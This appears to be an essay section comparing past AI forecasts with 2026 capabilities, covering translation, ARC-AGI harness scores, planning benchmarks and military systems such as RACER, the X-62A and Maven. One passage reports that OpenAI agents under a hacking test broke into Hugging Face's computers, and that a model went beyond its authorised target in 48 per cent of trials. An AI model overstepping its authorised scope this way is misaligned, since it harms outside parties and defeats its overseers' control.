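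The XPT also improved on RAND's method by keeping the experts' answers separate from the superforecasters'. RAND had mixed specialists with volunteers from other panels, so nobody could tell whether the specialists knew more. In the XPT, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else, and the experts' forecasts were more accurate on these four tests. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and there was little evidence that their skill extended to AI.

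Even with better questions, a survey's results depend on who answers. To try to address this, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. This is much better than relying on RAND's contacts or on whoever chose to publish a prediction, but it can't show what people who never entered the field would have said.

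A tournament also cannot quickly check forecasts for 2050 or 2100. For some questions about the distant future, the Institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would answer. This encourages people to think carefully about each other's opinions, but a participant could earn the reward by predicting a mistake everyone else was making.

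## Which of the predicted capabilities exist in 2026

By 2026 machines could translate, take dictation and learn unfamiliar games. More than 100,000 people were using one of the Pentagon's AI systems. Most of these abilities came decades later than forecast, and several of the predicted military machines were still being tested.

### Translation and speech

Google moved its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. Since then, an intelligence officer who knows no Russian has been able to follow most Russian articles well enough to decide which ones need an expert. The best-known test of translation systems is a yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation, where people mark the errors in the systems' translations of news, literary passages and other texts the systems have not seen. In 2024, general-purpose language models, which learn by predicting the next word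 in large amounts of text, took many of the top places.

The organisers still concluded that translation was not solved. Systems do worse on languages with little written material to learn from, and they can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

Speech recognition has also reached the level that forecasters predicted. In 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of about 5 per cent on recorded telephone conversations, roughly the rate it had measured for professional transcribers. That is close to the standard for the "talking typewriter", which had to be as accurate as a human typist. Samuel's telephone translator now exists too. Some mobile phones have translated calls as people speak since 2024.

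Speech recognisers still make many more errors when several people talk at once in a noisy room. They also sometimes invent text, whereas a typist who can't hear a word usually leaves a gap. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper program had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of the recordings they tested. An invented sentence in a military order is much more dangerous than a gap, because the reader can't see from the transcript that it needs checking.

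### Common sense

Michie used Terry Winograd's sentences about city councilmen to show that translation needs knowledge of the world. About forty years later, the computer scientist Hector Levesque built a test from sentences of this kind. Each has a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing one word changes which one it means. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of the answers right.

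John Everett's *A Protean Technology*, a 2018 article for DARPA's sixtieth anniversary, still listed human common sense among the next challenges for AI researchers. By the end of 2019 language models were correctly interpreting about 90 per cent of the sentences in Hector Levesque's test of common sense.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the sentences were already on the internet, where the models could have learned some of the answers, and because choosing between two answers is easier than noticing a fact that nobody has mentioned. But the models do many things that Earnest wanted in 1975. For instance, they can detect that his two reports of a destroyer can't both be right, without anyone first writing a rule about ships.

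Some failures came from models relying too heavily on a familiar case. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon says she can't operate on a boy because he is her son, which puzzles listeners who assume that the surgeon is a man. When people changed the riddle in 2024 to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, several leading models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. Winston had warned that someone who reasons by analogy must know where the analogy stops applying.

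More serious failures involve limits that people take for granted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. A person taking such a test would normally know not to attack an outside company, even if the instructions did not mention it. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

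These figures are only indirect evidence about common sense, because a model may understand a limit and still ignore it. The zero also comes from the company that sells the model, and it covers only one kind of situation. A user who needs a machine to respect unstated limits would want independent testing in many other kinds of situations.

### From Evans's drawings to unfamiliar games

Evans's ANALOGY program worked out how one drawing became another and applied the same change to a third. ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder version of this task. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver has to draw the answer, whereas Evans's program chose from five. When the test came out in March 2025, ordinary language models scored close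 to zero. In February 2026 the foundation verified a score of 84.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, find out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one test set-up and 99.9 per cent with another, on games that ARC Prize does not fully publish.

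The set-ups differ in how much earlier information the model can use. A game may take hundreds of moves, and the testing program, called a harness, sends the model a series of separate requests. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also carries forward the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record of earlier play when it becomes too long to keep in full.

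Suppose that on move 20 the model infers that a red switch opens a door only after a blue one has been pressed, but it writes down only "red opens door". The Standard harness discards the rest of the reasoning, so on move 60 the model has to rediscover the rule. With the Provider Adapter, the model still has the reasoning that led to the rule.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
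|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, so most of the errors in the Standard harness probably occurred because information was lost, not because the model couldn't understand the games. OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

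Many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected the comparison, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness Astra led by 55 points, which is still a very large improvement. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the 99.9 per cent shows more about what a customer could get from the complete product.

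Astra is the closest anybody has come to the universal game player that AI specialists expected by 1980, which had to learn a new game as a person would. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels in the ARC games. Earlier programs had mastered Go and chess by playing millions of games, far more than any person plays. But the ARC games are small, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. ARC Prize points out that the real world is not like this, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

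### Planning

Planning researchers still use descendants of the STRIPS notation, in which each action has conditions and effects. In a typical benchmark, the solver must list every action that leads from a starting position to a goal, and a checking program rejects the list if any step is illegal. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave such problems to several language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planner that searches systematically through possible actions.

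The researchers then replaced the names of the objects and actions with meaningless ones. The logic of the problems was unchanged, but GPT-5 solved fewer of them. The usual meanings of words such as "truck" and "load" had evidently helped it. Those meanings are useful in ordinary logistics, but they could mislead a planner when things don't behave as usual.

Unlike someone solving a formal problem, who is given every relevant fact, a staff officer has to find the facts, notice mistakes and start again when something fails. The research organisation METR tests models on tasks closer to this, mostly in software. It times skilled people on the tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a little over two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Newer models have gone well beyond two hours.

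Success half of the time is a low standard for military work. Even if each of a plan's ten parts has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole plan has only about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) if nobody checks them. The length of task a model can finish half of the time is therefore a poor guide to the work a headquarters could leave to it.

### Who reports on the military systems

Most public information about current military AI comes from the people who buy or sell it. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examined the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and found that many praised recent progress, then named a remaining problem as the reason for more funding. Officials talk in the same way. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, praised one AI system at a conference in September 2026, then said the department needed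 money from Congress for secure data centres. Such statements may be accurate, but they are not independent tests of what the systems can do.

### Vehicles that drive across country

DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, comes closest to the land vehicle of the 1983 plan. It developed software that can drive various vehicles off-road without satellite navigation or a prior map. DARPA (2024) reported that in late 2023, vehicles with nobody aboard drove themselves around a 15-square-mile area of military land in Texas.

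DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes two later trials with soldiers. In one, in October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood paired a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket that throws a line of explosives across a minefield to blast a path. SRI's 1982 plan had also included a mine clearer, for which the Army needed better navigation and a way to locate mines. The 2025 vehicle had the navigation, and it didn't need to locate each mine because the explosives cleared the whole path.

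In November soldiers sent smaller RACER vehicles on reconnaissance during a mock battle in California. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, said such a robot could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. The vehicle in the 1983 plan was supposed to travel up to 50 km at up to 60 km/h. DARPA described RACER's speed only as "mission-relevant", so it is unclear from its announcement whether the new vehicles meet the 1983 target.

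RACER was a successful demonstration, but its vehicles are not yet standard Army equipment. The programme was ending in January 2026, and DARPA was encouraging private investors to develop the technology further. Soldiers gave the vehicles their missions in the trials. Even so, the vehicles were a great improvement on the land vehicle of the 1980s, which could lose track of the road because of a shadow.

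### Aircraft flown by AI

The X-62A is a modified fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents flew it through 27 interceptions in eight flights in April 2026. Earlier tests had mostly used simulated data about the target. This time an infrared sensor tracked a real T-38 jet by its heat, and the AI used those readings to steer into an attack position.

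Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the X-62A an "operational combat aircraft". The Air Force's statement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, more accurately treats it as a testbed. Lockheed Martin also reported the number of interceptions but not the number of failed attempts, if any. A human safety pilot is aboard every test flight and can take over, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. The flights showed that AI can act on noisy readings from a real sensor, at least against a single aircraft over a familiar range.

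The Air Force is also buying uncrewed jets to fly beside its fighters. In June 2026, it ordered production of the first two types, from General Atomics and Anduril. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports a plan for more than 150 by the end of the decade. The Air Force had not yet chosen the main supplier of the software that will fly them autonomously, but expected to do so by summer 2027.

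In July a prototype of Anduril's aircraft fired a live missile at a "digital target", which existed only as data. *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from the investment site Primary Ignition, reports that Anduril's software received the target's position and a human operator then authorised the shot. The Air Force says that only a person may authorise the release of a weapon. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, Stassis (2026) reported in December that the General Atomics aircraft had also fired at a digital target, from an internal weapons bay. The tests showed that both aircraft could launch a missile, but did not require them to find and recognise an enemy that was trying to hide.

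Herzfeld and his co-authors expected demonstrations of unmanned aircraft finding or attacking targets on their own by the early 1990s. Tests in 2026 have shown most of the required capabilities, including interception without a pilot's guidance and a missile launch from an uncrewed jet, but on different aircraft. If "on their own" means that no person approves the attack, that part of the forecast is unfulfilled because the Air Force has chosen to require human approval.

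### Aids for the planning staff

Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI planning tools, has similar aims to the naval battle-management system in the 1983 plan. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Indo-Pacific command planned to use the tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

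An advertisement for Scale AI's eBook *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut planning time by 36 per cent. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports only that teams completed one stage of planning, mission analysis, 36 per cent faster in tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". If mission analysis takes ten of the forty hours that a staff spends on a plan, cutting it by 36 per cent saves 3.6 hours, or 9 per cent of the total. The result is plausible, but outsiders cannot judge how much time a planning staff would save without knowing who ran the tests, how large the teams were and what tasks they did.

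Scale AI's staff were more cautious at the start of the year. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) referred to "the prototype systems of today" and described agents running thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan as a future capability. The Army has a separate planning aid, COA-GPT, which is experimental according to Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Both are best described as prototypes that military staffs have begun to try.

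Commanders still choose the plan and answer for it. At an Army conference in May 2026, Major General John Cogbill said that AI could not take over a commander's responsibility or acceptance of risk, according to DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*. In 1984, Brooks thought it inconceivable that a sane person would soon rely on a machine's battle plan. The armed forces now use machines to draft and test plans, but do not rely on them in the way he meant.

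### Maven

Maven is the clearest case of a fielded system. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to analyse drone video, and the company Palantir later turned it into a command-and-control program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other data from more than 150 sources. Neural networks trained on millions of labelled images pick out objects and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Another part of the program suggests which weapon to use on each target.

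Mazol said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, before the American war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven helped the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units in October, having already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

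RAND's weapons panel expected computers to correlate intelligence accurately by about 1974. Maven correlates intelligence on a large scale, but the published figures measure speed and use, not accuracy. A count of targets struck includes any that the system or its users identified wrongly. Without error rates from the war, there is no way to tell whether Maven is accurate, as RAND's forecast requires.

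People are supposed to judge Maven's suggestions before anyone acts on them, and speed affects how well they can do so. The head of the Pentagon's mapping agency said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. An Army corps reportedly needed only about 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell of 2,000 in the Iraq war. The two claims describe different situations, but if 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have to deal with 50, which leaves

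3,600 / 50 = 72 seconds

for each one. That might be enough to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher, but not to find out who is in the building beside it.

Earnest predicted that computers could not play a major role in command and intelligence until they were as resilient as people. Maven plays a major role, so either machines have become that resilient or he was wrong that they needed to be. The second explanation is more likely for much of Maven's work, because a good deal of its data comes from sensors and people can handle the conflicts it misses.

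*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses. Stanley admitted in September that the department was not yet good at connecting its supply records back to the manufacturers. DART showed in 1990 that planning programs could be very useful in logistics, but such programs still depend on well-kept records.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

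Ukraine has used drones with automatic terminal guidance in combat. The operator chooses a target, flies the drone towards it and marks it on the screen. An onboard computer then tracks the target through the camera and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated that such automation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to fewer than two. The estimate did not come from a controlled comparison, and the benefit depends on weather, jamming and the target. The tracker can also lose a vehicle that drives behind trees.

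The American Maverick missile, which entered service in 1972, could already lock on to a target by following a patch of contrast in a television picture. Cheap processors have now made this affordable for small drones, and learned vision programs can follow a vehicle even when its appearance changes. SRI's sentry also had to identify enemies, which neither the missile nor the drone has to do. South Korea tested armed sentry robots on its border in about 2010, but they stood in fixed positions where any movement was suspicious, and a person decided whether to fire.

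### The forecasts and what arrived

The arrival dates below are approximate because each ability improved gradually. They mark when an ability came into practical use, unless the table specifies a prototype or demonstration.

| Predicted capability | Forecast date | Approximate arrival | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of scientific and general text | 1957–1959 (Dostert); 1970s (RAND) | 2016 | Good, but about 40 to 60 years late |
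| Talking typewriter | Prototype in the mid-1980s | 1997 for dictation; 2017 for conversation | Good, but late |
| Machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | Probably the 2020s | Likely, but the forecast named no test |
| Universal game player | Prototype by 1980 | 2026, on small games | Close |
| Automated intelligence system that connects facts and draws inferences | Prototype in the early 1980s | 2020s | Partial, because it still misses things people take for granted |
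| Accurate correlation of intelligence by computer | 1974 or earlier | Early 2020s | Good on use; accuracy unpublished |
| Robot scout that crosses open country | 1992–1994 | Demonstrated in 2025 | Partial |
| Unmanned aircraft that find or attack targets on their own | Demonstrated by the early 1990s | Separate parts demonstrated in 2026 | Partial, with people authorising weapons |
| Battle-management system that proposes and tests plans | About 1993 | Prototypes in 2025–2026 | Partial |
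| Robot sentry | 1984 | Fixed sentries on trial in about 2010 | Weak |
| Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 (median in Michie's poll) | No agreed date | Open |

The civilian abilities match their forecasts better than the military ones, partly because a translation program can be useful even if a person has to correct its mistakes, whereas a robot scout has to cope with every ditch on its route. Several of the military machines depend on permission as well as technology. If the Air Force keeps a person in charge of every missile, it will never have an aircraft that fully matches Herzfeld's description, however good the software becomes.

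### Learned from examples, as the Navy had hoped

Nearly every capability in the table that arrived after 2010 relies on neural networks trained on data. DARPA's 1983 plan had relied on thousands of hand-written rules. RACER's engineers train networks on what the vehicle's sensors record. When the vehicle moves to unfamiliar terrain, they retrain the networks, which Young says now takes a day instead of weeks.

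The planners of the 1980s wanted machines that could learn, but they expected people to supply a large stock of rules first and the machines to learn more rules of the same kind. They did not plan for a machine that would acquire most of its knowledge as billions of numbers.

The change made faults harder to diagnose and correct. DARPA's best reply to its critics in the 1980s was that a technician could read a faulty rule and correct it. Nobody can do that with a network's weights. An engineer can retrain a vehicle that keeps mistaking shadows for ditches, but may not know exactly what the retraining changed. Everett reported that by 2018 DARPA was paying for research to make AI programs explain their decisions.

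Hand-written methods are also still in use. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on rapid search and on judgements that people had programmed, and planners such as LAMA still work by systematic search. Astra combines learned and rule-based methods. While playing the ARC games, it made up a shorthand for each one and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which look much like STRIPS actions. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze, added rules for combat and built a model of the patrolling guards. Researchers of the 1970s were therefore right that explicit rules are useful for planning, but they did not expect a machine that had learned from text to write the rules itself.

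In 1958 the Navy forecast that later models of the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples, would have abilities such as recognising people and translating speech. Ordinary products of the 2020s have these abilities, and they learned them as Rosenblatt's machine learned, by adjusting weights after mistakes. The Navy had the general method right 25 years before DARPA's plan, which relied mainly on a different one.

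However, the machine the Navy described could not have done these things. Rosenblatt's rule adjusted only one layer of weights, and Minsky and Papert had shown how little one layer can do. The method that researchers adopted widely after 1986, called backpropagation, works out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to an error. Suppose a weight *w* affects a middle unit *h*, which affects the output *y*. The effect of the weight on the error *E* is then

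dE/dw = dE/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw

If raising *w* slightly raises *h* by twice as much, raising *h* raises *y* by half as much, and raising *y* reduces the error by three times as much, then raising *w* reduces the error by 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 times as much. The program therefore raises *w* a little and repeats the calculation for every other weight. This does not work with Rosenblatt's units, which were either on or off, because a very small change in a weight usually does not change their output.

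The method also needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1958. The Mark I perceptron had 512 association units and eight outputs, so it had at most 4,096 adjustable weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, about 43 million times as many. With a better learning rule and enormous amounts of training text, machines could do much of what had been announced in 1958, about sixty years after the Navy expected the first one to read and write.
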